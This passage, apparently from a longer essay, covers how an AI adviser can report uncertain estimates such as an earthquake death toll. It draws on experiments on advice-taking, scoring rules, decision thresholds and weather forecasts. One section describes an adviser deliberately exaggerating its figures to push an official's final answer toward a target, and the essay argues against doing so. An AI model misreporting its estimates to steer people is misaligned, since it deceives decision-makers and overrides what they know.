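*Expertise.* Logg and colleagues compared 301 ordinary participants with 70 American national security professionals. The professionals gave less weight to advice, whatever its source, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary people who received the algorithm's advice. But the test had only three forecasting questions, and the advice was badly wrong on one of them. The advice's average Brier score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.34, worse than the 0.25 for answering "50%" every time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these experts resisted advice, but weak evidence that doing so usually makes experts less accurate. Kovach and colleagues cite research in which radiologists gave an AI's reading of X-rays less weight than it deserved.

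An expert should give an adviser's figure less weight than a novice does, because the expert's own error is smaller. If an expert's error is 0.5 on the logarithmic scale and the AI's is 1.4, the expert should give the AI's figure a weight of only 0.11. But experts in one subject may also discount an AI too heavily on questions where their expertise doesn't help.

If people do give less weight to algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, they will tend to discount advisers that estimate very uncertain quantities. When a well-calibrated adviser's 90% ranges extend a factor of ten either way, its best guess will be off by more than a factor of two about 62% of the time. An official who compares each best guess with the final count will see frequent apparent failures. Feedback should therefore show how often the adviser's ranges contained the truth, as well as how far off its best guesses were.

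*Stakes.* Money made people somewhat more careful in the film experiments. In the second study, people who could lose money asked the AI about fewer of the six questions than those who could not (4.9 versus 5.4), and a larger share of their answers were correct (17% versus 10%). But even with money at stake, people with AI said "I don't know" far less often than people without it. The stakes were only 10 cents a question, so the effect could be quite different for a decision about rescue teams.

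Officials may give no weight to an estimate that takes several clicks to find. In the city-manager game, players sometimes had to type a code to see the personal AI's advice. They saw it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25% when it had ten, partly because some ran out of time. Twenty of the 69 players did not see it in any of these rounds. The tasks and their order also changed with the code length, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

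### Exaggerating to make up for low weight

An adviser that expects people to give its numbers too little weight could exaggerate them. In Liu and Sinchaisri's theory, an adviser chooses its recommendation to move the user's final answer to a target. If the official starts at 12,000 and gives the AI's number half the weight on a logarithmic scale, the AI has to report 750 to get a final answer of 3,000.

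The researchers tested a version of this strategy against a competing adviser. When the personal AI's number was too high, the employer's AI gave one that was too low by the same amount, and vice versa. The players' average error was 24.9 with this strategy and 30.3 with ordinary advice, but the difference could have been due to chance. The researchers could calculate the misleading number only because they already knew the right answer.

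A real adviser doesn't know the answer. In the earthquake example, the best combined estimate is 7,500, but an AI aiming for a final answer of 3,000 would cancel out everything the official knows. If the official gave the AI's 750 a weight of 0.67, more than the AI expected, the final answer would be about 1,900. An adviser can earn more weight by showing its evidence and how often its past ranges contained the true value. This also lets the official give it less weight when the evidence is poor.

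## Fitting the answer to the decision

Different decisions call for different numbers from the same estimate. The earthquake adviser's estimate has a median of 3,000 deaths and a 90% range of 300 to 30,000. Given that estimate, a finance ministry should plan for 8,000 deaths and a mortuary service perhaps for 18,000. An official deciding whether to send a field hospital mainly needs a probability.

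### Which number for which choice

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that asking for the "best" prediction means little unless the person asking says how errors will be scored or names a summary to predict, such as the mean. He simulated three forecasters of a volatile asset price over 100,000 days. A statistician who knew how the prices were generated forecast the mean each day, while a pessimist always said 0.05 and an optimist always said 5. The pessimist had a slightly smaller average error than the statistician (0.96 against 0.97). The optimist did best when Gneiting divided each error by the forecast. The statistician did best only on squared error, which rewards forecasting the mean.

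The table matches four choices about the earthquake with the number each one needs.

| Choice | Number needed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| How much money to set aside for a fixed payment per death | Mean | 8,000 |
| Which figure to publish, if too high and too low are equally bad | Median | 3,000 |
| How many mortuary places to prepare, if each missing place is nine times as bad as a spare one | 90th percentile | 18,000 |
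| Whether to send a hospital that is useful only above 1,000 deaths | Chance of more than 1,000 | 78% |

For the mortuary, the official can ask whether one more place is worth preparing. If a missing place is 9 times as bad as a spare one, another place is worth preparing as long as the chance that someone will need it is above 10%. At 10%, the expected harm of not having the place (0.1 × 9) equals the expected waste of preparing it (0.9 × 1). There is a 10% chance of more than 18,000 deaths, so the official should prepare 18,000 places. If a missing place were 19 times as bad as a spare one, the threshold would be 5%, and the official should prepare 30,000, the top of the 90% range.

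The same reasoning applies to developers who score an adviser's estimates. About half of the respondents in one business survey that Gneiting cites used percentage error as a measure. But an estimate that is too low can be wrong by at most 100% of the true value, while one that is too high can be wrong by thousands of percent. Under the earthquake belief, the answer with the smallest average percentage error is about 420 deaths. A developer who trained an adviser on this measure would teach it to give answers one-seventh of its own median.

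### Where the choice changes

A decision threshold is the value of the uncertain quantity at which the best action changes. For the field hospital it is 1,000 deaths, because the official takes a lower toll as a sign that local hospitals can treat the injured. Whether a 78% chance of passing that threshold is enough depends on the costs. Suppose that sending the hospital costs $4 million, and that the official values the good it does at $10 million if more than 1,000 people have died and at nothing otherwise. If p is the chance of more than 1,000 deaths, sending it gains, in millions of dollars, an average of

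10p − 4

This is positive when p is above 40%. At 78%, the average gain is $3.8 million.

The official doesn't need an exact probability here. Correcting the adviser's overconfidence lowered the chance from 78% to 71%, which is still far above the break-even point of 40%. Foreign search teams are useful only above 10,000 deaths, and the same correction raised the chance of that from 20% to 27%. If their break-even point were 25%, the correction would reverse the decision. An adviser with little time should therefore check the probabilities close to a break-even point.

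Officials often want a plain yes or no rather than a probability. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, explains how scientists can give one when officials ask whether something is safe. "Safe" implies some acceptable level of certainty, so once the officials have defined that level, scientists can answer without qualification. In the same way, an adviser can say "send the hospital" once the official has supplied the costs.

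Thresholds also help with estimates that nobody can check, such as the cost of saving a life. *Economic Evaluation of Environmental Health Interventions to Support Decision Making* describes threshold analysis, which finds the value an input would need to take to change the decision. The hypothetical charity saves a life for $5,000 if protection prevents 20% of deaths. A donor who could save a life elsewhere for $7,000 should switch if protection prevents fewer than about 14% of deaths and the other inputs are right. The donor can put that one question to a specialist. (If the charity came top of a long list, the optimizer's curse is a reason to lower the estimate first.)

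### When to wait for better information

Suppose a survey could show within a day whether more than 1,000 people have died. The official would save $4 million in the 22% of cases where nobody needs the hospital, which is worth about $860,000 on average. But the injured would wait a day longer in the other 78%. If that delay removes a tenth of the good the hospital does, or $1 million, the average loss is about $780,000. The survey is then worth only about $80,000, and if it costs $500,000, the official should send the hospital at once.

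If a day's delay reduced the hospital's benefit by only 2%, the same survey would be worth about $700,000. Waiting makes even more sense for decisions such as how many schools to rebuild, where a day's delay hardly matters and the estimate may improve greatly.

Information has no value if no result could change the choice. Suppose the survey is right only 80% of the time, whether the toll is high or low. If it finds fewer than 1,000 deaths, the chance of more than 1,000 falls from 78% to 48%. This is still above 40%, so the official should send the hospital whatever the result, and shouldn't pay for the survey or wait for it.

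People sometimes put off a decision to wait for information that is unlikely to change it. Van der Bles and colleagues describe an experiment by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir in which students imagined a chance to buy a holiday. Students who didn't yet know whether they had passed an exam were much less likely to book than students who knew, and were willing to pay a small sum to postpone the decision. Yet most students booked if they knew they had passed, and most also booked if they knew they had failed, so there was little reason to wait for the result. An adviser that reports a wide range may cause similar delays unless it also says whether waiting would help.

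### Whether stated uncertainty improves decisions

The best evidence comes from weather forecasts. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012), students managed a company that kept a town's roads free of ice. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the details. Each of 304 students decided whether to salt the roads on 120 simulated winter nights. Salting cost $1,000, and not salting cost $6,000 if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting therefore had the lower expected cost whenever the chance of freezing was above one in six, or about 17%. Students earned real money if they managed their budgets well.

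All the students saw a forecast temperature. Some also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of days out of 100, and others saw a computer's advice on whether to salt. The table shows the average expected loss per night compared with the best possible decisions, for students who began with the more accurate forecasts.

| Forecast | Loss per night | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
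| Temperature alone | $330 | 2.1 |
| Temperature and advice | $293 | 2.2 |
| Temperature and percentage chance | $223 | 2.6 |
| Temperature and days out of 100 | $205 | 2.8 |

Stating the chance of freezing cut the loss by about a third and raised trust. The advice was correct by the one-in-six rule, but students often ignored it, and it made no significant difference on its own. In a second experiment, explaining the advice didn't help either.

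The students still decided badly. Someone who ignored every forecast and salted every night would have spent $1,000 a night, less than any group's average expected cost. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students who saw a percentage wrongly left the roads unsalted 65% of the time, compared with 51% for students who saw only a temperature. A 20% chance may have sounded too small to act on. An official who hears "a 20% chance of more than 10,000 deaths" could make the same mistake, so the adviser should state the break-even chance beside that figure.

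A third experiment gave students both the percentage and the advice. Their average expected cost was $1,034 a night, compared with $1,121 for students who saw only the temperature. LeClerc concludes that advisers should combine the two, but the experiment had no group that saw the percentage without advice. Students who saw both still left the roads unsalted 60% of the time when the chance was just above 17%, so the advice doesn't seem to have corrected that error.

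The accuracy of the first forecasts also mattered. Among students who began with forecasts whose errors were twice as large, stating the chance of freezing made no significant difference to decisions or trust. That is discouraging for an adviser on very uncertain quantities, whose first best guess may well be far off.

Most other research on forecasts agrees that stating probabilities helps. *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities* (Ripberger, Bell and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 327 studies. Nearly all of those comparing probabilities with single-value forecasts found that probabilities improved decisions, trust or understanding. However, broad statements that nobody can ever be sure can reduce trust. The review also found that people usually understand "30%" but may not know what event it refers to, so the adviser should define the event. *Uncertainty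 Information & Non-Expert Decisions* (Joslyn, 2021) adds that the benefits don't depend on higher education.

These studies are mainly about future weather, whereas this morning's death toll is mostly a matter of existing fact. When van der Bles and colleagues reviewed the field in 2019, they knew of no systematic study of how stating uncertainty about existing facts affects decisions.

Experiments with AI have found smaller gains. Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, asked 445 people to judge cases such as whether a student would pass a class. People were much more accurate when they saw the AI's prediction than when they worked alone. Seeing its uncertainty as well improved accuracy a little further, though the result was barely significant (p = 0.049). In a second experiment with 600 people, neither showing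 a range instead of one probability nor using dots instead of a needle made a significant difference. The researchers had checked the displayed uncertainty against the correct answers beforehand, which would be impossible for an earthquake that happened this morning.

Stating uncertainty can also make people less confident in their decisions. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found this effect among users of a forecasting tool. But their confidence had no significant relation to their performance, so the loss of confidence doesn't show that they decided worse.

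It is also unclear whether 90% is the most useful level for a range. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) warns against generalizing about the best level from a single experiment. A threshold probability partly avoids this problem because it addresses the decision directly.

### Uncertainty that resists a probability

The economist Charles Manski objects to precise numbers that rest on doubtful assumptions, which he calls "incredible certitude". His main example in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018) is the Congressional Budget Office, which predicts how proposed American laws will affect the federal budget. In 2010 it predicted that President Obama's health reforms would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and in 2017 that partly repealing them would reduce deficits by $337 billion. It gave no range for either figure, although in 2017 it warned in words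 that the estimate was uncertain. Manski suggests publishing a low and a high figure, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles. Otherwise, he argues, readers have to guess the size of the error, and officials who take a forecast as exact see no value in better research or in diversifying across policies.

Manski also recommends starting with the bounds that follow from assumptions weak enough to be credible. This shows readers how much of an answer comes from the data and how much from the assumptions. But for the earthquake, the only bounds nobody could dispute are the number of bodies already counted and the number of people in the shaken area, and that range is too wide to help the official decide whether to send a hospital.

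Another approach is to look for plans that work tolerably well whatever the probabilities are. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed one version, called robust decision making. Analysts test a proposed plan against hundreds or thousands of possible futures, identify the conditions in which it fails, and look for changes that would make it fail less badly.

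One simple rule of this kind compares plans by regret, which is how much worse a plan turns out than the best plan for what actually happened. The table applies this rule to the hospital, using the perfect survey that costs $500,000 and causes a day's delay. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Plan | Gain if over 1,000 died | Gain if fewer died | Largest regret | Average gain at 78% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
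| Send the hospital now | 6.0 | −4.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Survey first | 4.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Send nothing | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 |

An official who trusts the 78% should send the hospital now. One who trusts no probability might survey first, because that plan has the smallest possible regret. This caution costs about $400,000 on average if the 78% is right, but almost nothing at the corrected figure of 71%. Northwestern University's *US climate policy should be thought of more like insurance* (2026) reports that Manski similarly recommends that governments limit the worst climate outcomes instead of relying on firm predictions.

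The official may also be unsure how good the adviser is. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) models a person who doesn't know the quality of an AI's predictions. It is much harder for such a person to construct a rule that makes real use of the AI and is still guaranteed to do better than ignoring it.

Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Quantification*, raise a different objection. They accept that a doctor can use a 70% chance of bacterial infection, but they worry about scores in cases where a patient keeps returning with vague, changing complaints and the doctor wonders whether the cause is abuse at home. People can reasonably interpret such a situation in several ways, and more data wouldn't necessarily settle which is right. The doctor also has to decide whether to ask directly, what to write down, and how to avoid endangering the patient, and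 they fear a score would draw attention away from these questions. They would prefer an AI to suggest giving the patient more time to talk, and want doctors, ethicists and patient advocates to work out such wording together. They report no experiment on whether this improves care.

Their argument doesn't apply to a death toll, which has a true value even if nobody knows it. It is stronger for the cost of saving a life, because comparing a child's death averted with a family's higher income requires a value judgment, and evidence can't show whether that judgment falls inside a 90% range. An adviser should show how the answer changes with the value chosen, and leave the choice to the donor.

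A common reply to all these objections is that anyone who makes a decision has accepted some odds anyway. As Issues in Science and Technology notes, decision theory defines people's probabilities by the gambles they will take. An official who sends the hospital now, without surveying first, acts as if the chance of more than 1,000 deaths were above 70%. One who surveys first acts as if it were between 10% and 70%, and one who does nothing acts as if it were below 10%. Stating the probability lets other people challenge it.

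The reply is useful but incomplete. A choice reveals only a range of odds, and only if we know how the person values the outcomes. Some combinations of choices fit no odds. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. To explain both preferences, red and black in the unknown urn would each need a probability below one half, which is impossible. Officials who distrust an unfamiliar probability may behave the same way. The adviser can still show them which odds would justify each plan.

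### When an adviser should decline to give a number

An adviser should decline to give a number when the question has no factual answer, such as how much a child's life is worth compared with a family's income. If the question is too vague, it should wait until the decision-maker explains what to count. If the evidence is weak, it should give a wider range and describe the evidence, because the decision-maker will still need a number.

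When an adviser withholds an estimate, people often make their own. In the first film-detail experiment, people without AI still answered most of the questions, although they could decline. Suppose the adviser refuses to estimate the chance of more than 1,000 deaths. An official who then guesses 50%, which is above the threshold for sending the hospital, sends it anyway and loses nothing. One who guesses 30%, which is below the threshold, keeps it at home and gives up an average of $3.8 million if the adviser's withheld estimate of 78% was right.

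If the adviser has no basis even for a wide range, it can still give the break-even point: "I can't estimate the toll yet. At the costs you gave me, the hospital is worth sending if you think there is more than a 40% chance that over 1,000 people have died." The official still has to guess, but only needs to guess whether the chance is above or below 40%.

### Three replies to the official

Suppose the official has written down a private estimate, told the adviser the costs of the field hospital, and asked how many people have died. A bare reply would be:

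"About 3,000 people have died."

This is the right median, but it sounds like a count. The official can't tell from it that the toll could be 300 or 30,000, or that there is a 22% chance that nobody needs the hospital.

A heavily hedged reply might be:

"The death toll is very hard to estimate at this stage, and early reports are often unreliable. Many people may have died, possibly thousands, but the true figure could be much lower or higher. I suggest following official sources for updates."

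Every sentence is defensible, but none gives a probability the official could compare with the 40% break-even chance. The last sentence is also little help, because the official is one of those sources.

A more useful reply would be:

"My best guess is that 3,000 people have died, with a 90% chance that the toll is between 300 and 30,000. The chance of more than 1,000 deaths is about 78%. At the costs you gave me, sending the hospital is worthwhile if that chance is above 40%, so I would send it now. The main unknown is the northern district, which hasn't reported. The toll could be far higher if apartment blocks collapsed there, and far lower if most people were outdoors. I would change my advice if new reports brought my best guess below about 800."

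The last figure assumes that the new reports narrow the range to a factor of four either way. A median of 800 would then mean about a 40% chance of more than 1,000 deaths.

Some features of this reply have more support than others.

| Feature | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A best guess with a range | Van der Bles and colleagues found little loss of trust | No range as wide as a factor of 100 |
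| The chance of passing the threshold | Joslyn and LeClerc found better decisions | Students, weather and no AI |
| Advice beside the probability | LeClerc found better decisions than with a temperature alone | No comparison with the probability alone |
| Reasons for a higher or lower toll | Chapman and Johnson found that thinking of differences weakened anchoring | No AI supplied the reasons |
| The range before the best guess | No direct test | Rests on how people shorten sentences |
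| What would change the advice | No direct test | Rests on the calculation above |

The reply leaves out the mean and the 90th percentile because the hospital decision doesn't depend on them. If the official forwards the reply to the finance ministry, someone there may multiply 3,000 by the payment per death and set aside less than half of what the government should expect to pay. The adviser should ask who else will use the estimate, and give the ministry 8,000, labelled as an average for budgeting.
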